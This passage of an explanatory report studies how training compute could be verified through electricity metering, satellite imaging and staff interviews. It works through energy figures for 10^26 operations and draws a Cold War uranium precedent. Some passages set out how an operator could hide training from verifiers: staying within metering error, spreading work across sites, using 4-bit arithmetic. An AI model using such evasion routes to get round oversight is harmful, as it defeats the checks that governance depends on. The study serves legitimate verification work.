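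Signatures would be useful alongside the chip-hour count. A new algorithm that raised an operator's utilisation above the assumed figure might also change the chips' power pattern, which would give the verifier a reason to ask about it.

### A worked example: 10^26 operations at a 100-megawatt site

An H100 can do 989 trillion fp16 operations a second, so a server with eight of them can do 7.9 × 10^15. Suppose the server draws 10.2 kilowatts and its chips reach 50% utilisation, counting only model operations. The server then uses 2.6 picojoules (pJ) per model operation. At a PUE of 1.2, that becomes 3.1 pJ at the utility meter.

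A training run of 10^26 model operations would use 3.1 × 10^14 joules, or 86 GWh. A 100-megawatt site uses that much in 36 days and 876 GWh in a year. If 5% of the year's electricity were unexplained, those 44 GWh would be enough for about 5 × 10^25 operations, five times the EU's threshold and half of California's.

These inputs vary in quality. Baker and colleagues say that training runs commonly reach about 50% utilisation, but the Nvidia clusters described earlier averaged about 20%. A PUE of 1.2 is good but realistic for a new site, and Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law made it the limit for data centres opening from July 2026. The weakest input is the 10.2 kilowatts, which is the maximum Nvidia lists for its own eight-H100 server. The servers that Newkirk and colleagues measured drew about a third less in training, so using the maximum probably overstates the energy each operation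 takes.

The first rows of the table change one input at a time, and the later rows are for newer hardware. The Rubin rows use Nvidia's rated speeds for a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 GPUs, at 50% utilisation, and assume that the 100 megawatts covers the whole site.

| Case | Energy per model operation at the meter | Electricity for 10^26 operations | Days at 100 MW | Operations in 5% of a year's energy |
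|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, fp16, as above | 3.1 pJ | 86 GWh | 36 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Server draws 6.7 kW | 2.0 pJ | 56 GWh | 23 | 8 × 10^25 |
| Utilisation of 35% | 4.4 pJ | 123 GWh | 51 | 4 × 10^25 |
| PUE of 1.5 | 3.9 pJ | 107 GWh | 45 | 4 × 10^25 |
| H100, 8-bit floating point | 1.5 pJ | 43 GWh | 18 | 1 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, fp16 | 1.25 pJ | 35 GWh | 14 | 1.3 × 10^26 |
| Rubin, 8-bit floating point | 0.28 pJ | 8 GWh | 3 | 6 × 10^26 |
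| Rubin, 4-bit floating point | 0.14 pJ | 4 GWh | 2 | 1.1 × 10^27 |

Reasonable adjustments to the H100 assumptions change the answer by less than a factor of two, but switching the chip and number format changes it by more than a factor of twenty. The Rubin figures for short formats are probably too optimistic, because real jobs are unlikely to reach 50% of such high rated speeds. Even at 10% of rated speed, a Rubin site training in 4-bit could do 2 × 10^26 operations with 5% of its yearly electricity.

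An unexplained share of 5% would also be a good result, because the earlier calculation of chip power from a site meter had an error of about 12% before any conversion to operations. In the H100 case, 12% of the year's energy would cover about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Kimpson and colleagues left open how to extend their hidden-compute bound β to many chips, so there is no worst-case figure for a site to compare with these estimates.

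Hidden work that stays within a 5% gap would have only 5 megawatts, so 10^26 operations would take almost two years on H100s. An operator that hid 5 megawatts at each of 20 such sites could finish in 36 days, if it could train one model across all of them. Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for this in *Verification for International AI Governance*, assuming that training spread over many locations will lose little efficiency. A verifier would therefore need to add up the unexplained energy across all of an operator's sites, even if each site's gap looks like ordinary measurement error.

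### Energy records that already exist

Utility bills are the most useful existing record. With a reading every 15 or 30 minutes, a verifier could compare the site's electricity use with the operations its chips report over the exact weeks of a declared training run, instead of a whole year. In the H100 example, a run of 10^26 operations uses less than 10% of a 100-megawatt site's annual electricity, so an error in the yearly total could hide much of the run.

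Official reporting is less detailed. A 2024 EU regulation requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report to a European database every year, unless they serve only defence or civil protection. They report their capacity, their total energy use and the part used by computing equipment, which together with the total gives the PUE, but not how much computation they did. The European Commission publishes only national and EU-wide totals, so an outsider can't look up a particular site.

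Any site that could quickly train a large model on H100s would exceed the 500-kilowatt limit. A site just under the limit could run about 390 H100s, which at 50% utilisation would need about 20 months to do 10^25 operations. Newer chips would need much less time.

The US Energy Information Administration collects utilities' electricity sales by type of customer, such as residential or commercial, so its figures don't show how much a single data centre uses. Newer US rules and proposals mostly concern connecting to the grid. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, requires new customers that want at least 75 megawatts to disclose their on-site backup generators. In October 2025 the US energy secretary asked the federal regulator to write rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts. These records help a verifier find large sites and learn about their generators, but a connection request shows only how much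 power a site might use.

None of these records was designed to check computation. A regulator with legal powers could ask for a site's interval electricity readings, match them to the operator's log of jobs, and check the totals against the on-chip counts. Two rival states would first need to agree on access to those readings.

### What satellite and thermal images add

Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings, substation and cooling equipment. Each type of transformer or cooling unit has a typical capacity, so an analyst can count the units and estimate the largest load the site could support. This estimate is often higher than the actual load, because operators install spare equipment and may fill the building gradually.

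A facility's power capacity is a weak guide to how much computation took place there. In a year, a 100-megawatt site full of H100s could do at most about 2 × 10^27 fp16 operations at the chips' rated speed. A Rubin site with the same capacity could do about 4 × 10^28 operations in 4-bit. An analyst who sees only the outside of the building can't tell which chips it holds or whether they ran at all.

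Thermal images show whether the cooling equipment is giving off heat, and so whether the site is operating. The images are coarse because the American Landsat satellites record heat in pixels about 100 metres across. The two in orbit together pass over a given place every eight days, so they would take four or five images during a 36-day training run, or fewer if it was cloudy. Each image captures one moment, and the heat an analyst sees also depends on the wind, the air temperature and the type of cooling.

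Images are most useful for finding undeclared sites. Harack and colleagues see satellite imagery and intelligence work as ways for one state to learn the broad outline of another's investment in computing and power without its cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that large AI data centres use an unusual amount of power for their size and often have their own substations, which makes them easier to spot. But an operator could spread its chips over many small sites or put them underground, and it is hard to trace a power station's output to all its users.

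For these reasons, Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger checks. Scher and Thiergart likewise recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of hoping to detect secret data centres. Images can still make cheating more expensive. For example, an operator that built a data centre underwater to avoid satellites would have to hire one of the few companies that know how, and someone at that company might report it.

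### A precedent: Soviet uranium

American intelligence analysts faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union was making for nuclear weapons. The main method, gaseous diffusion, used enormous amounts of electricity to pump uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture*, written for the CIA, explains the premise that a plant's output is directly proportional to the power it consumes.

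In 1958 a Soviet magazine printed a photograph of the control room that managed electricity in the Urals. Censors had covered the names and meters on the wall display. Charles Reeves, a CIA analyst who had run a similar control room in Boston, spent months working out which power station each symbol represented. He used more than 100 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, reports from returned prisoners of war, and photographs from balloons that had drifted over the region.

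In April 1959 Reeves, who had no access to the uranium plant at Verkh Neyvinsk or its meters, estimated that the plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15%. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane three months later showed that the estimate was about 10% too high.

Estimating uranium production from the power figures was much harder. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* describes how American analysts had reasonably accurate figures by 1965 for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants. But their estimates of the plants' efficiency, and therefore of production, were very uncertain, because they couldn't learn from a distance the details they needed about the equipment and how the Soviets ran it.

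The Soviet Union was also moving to centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas and use far less electricity than diffusion plants. A pilot centrifuge plant began work at the same site in 1957. In 1964 an American intelligence estimate concluded that significant production by centrifuges was unlikely, partly because the Soviet diffusion plants were so large. Bukharin writes that the full-scale centrifuge plant was finished that year, while Podvig (2011) writes in *History of Highly Enriched Uranium Production in Russia* that it started up in stages from 1964 to 1966.

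Podvig estimates that the new plant raised the site's capacity by about 40%, or 0.72 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment) a year. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kWh per unit. If early Soviet centrifuges used five times as much, the whole plant would have drawn about 20 megawatts, well inside the 150-megawatt margin of error in Reeves's estimate. Even a perfect repeat of that work would therefore have missed the plant. By 1971 centrifuges supplied almost four fifths of the site's capacity.

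A move to 4-bit arithmetic could mislead a verifier in the same way, because the chips would do more operations with about the same electricity. The CIA had to guess what machines were in the building, but inspectors under an AI agreement could go inside, identify the chips and measure their energy per operation. They would still need evidence of which number format the chips used, which is harder to get than a list of equipment.

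### Who favours off-chip metering, and who doubts it

Baker and colleagues give the most detailed case for metering. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle catch violations on its own. One layer combines off-chip sensors with re-execution of declared work. Its main advantage is that a verifier could add simple sensors from suppliers it trusts to existing chips, whereas features inside a chip depend on the chip's designer and manufacturer. They concede that sensors give only a rough picture of what happens inside a chip, so the method suits rules that can tolerate some undeclared computing.

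That tolerance may shrink over time. Baker and colleagues expect the total supply of compute to grow and AI systems to need less of it for the same capability, so the same unexplained percentage would be enough for more dangerous work each year. They think off-chip methods are most likely to be useful in the early stages of an agreement, or for longer if society becomes better at withstanding misuse of AI.

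Kimpson and colleagues' worst-case bound, based on measurements of one A100, gives reason to doubt this method. It means that a verifier can't get a guarantee from the electricity meter alone, though it doesn't show that a real operator could hide as much work as the bound allows across a large site unnoticed.

Scher and Thiergart also doubt that power readings can reliably distinguish kinds of work when a state is trying to cheat, though they think it might be feasible if the verifier could temporarily see the operator's code. One alternative they favour is to physically limit the network connections between groups of chips, which doesn't require counting operations. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have enough outside bandwidth to send text to customers but too little to join a large training run.

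Another objection is that totals are the wrong thing to measure. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* considers rules such as allowing only approved models to run, or banning certain uses of them, which a site could break without performing any extra operations. Cankaya would instead put devices on the network cables to record fingerprints of the data that passes through, then rerun a random sample of the jobs. The analogue sensors in this design are meant to detect secret radio or sound signals leaving the site, not to measure computation, although the plan includes some resource accounting as an extra defence.

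That objection is strong for rules about how people use AI, but much weaker for a rule that limits the total size of a training run. A network record also covers only the chips attached to the monitored cables. An undeclared cluster with its own network would not appear in it, but would still draw power through the site's supply.

Cankaya also points out that in any of these systems, a mismatch between two records doesn't show whether someone cheated or a device failed. The system won't deter operators if they can blame every surplus on a faulty sensor, but the agreement will collapse if the verifier treats every surplus as cheating. Cankaya wants both sides to test the equipment first to learn what ordinary faults look like, and to agree in advance on how an investigation would proceed.

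Staff could help settle such disputes. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, since a large hidden job would need engineers to run it and managers to approve it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors, not counting Microsoft's staff. If one site used more energy than its chips' reports explain, interviewers could start there. Baker and colleagues warn that this check will weaken if AI systems take over more of the engineering, because fewer people would know about a hidden run.
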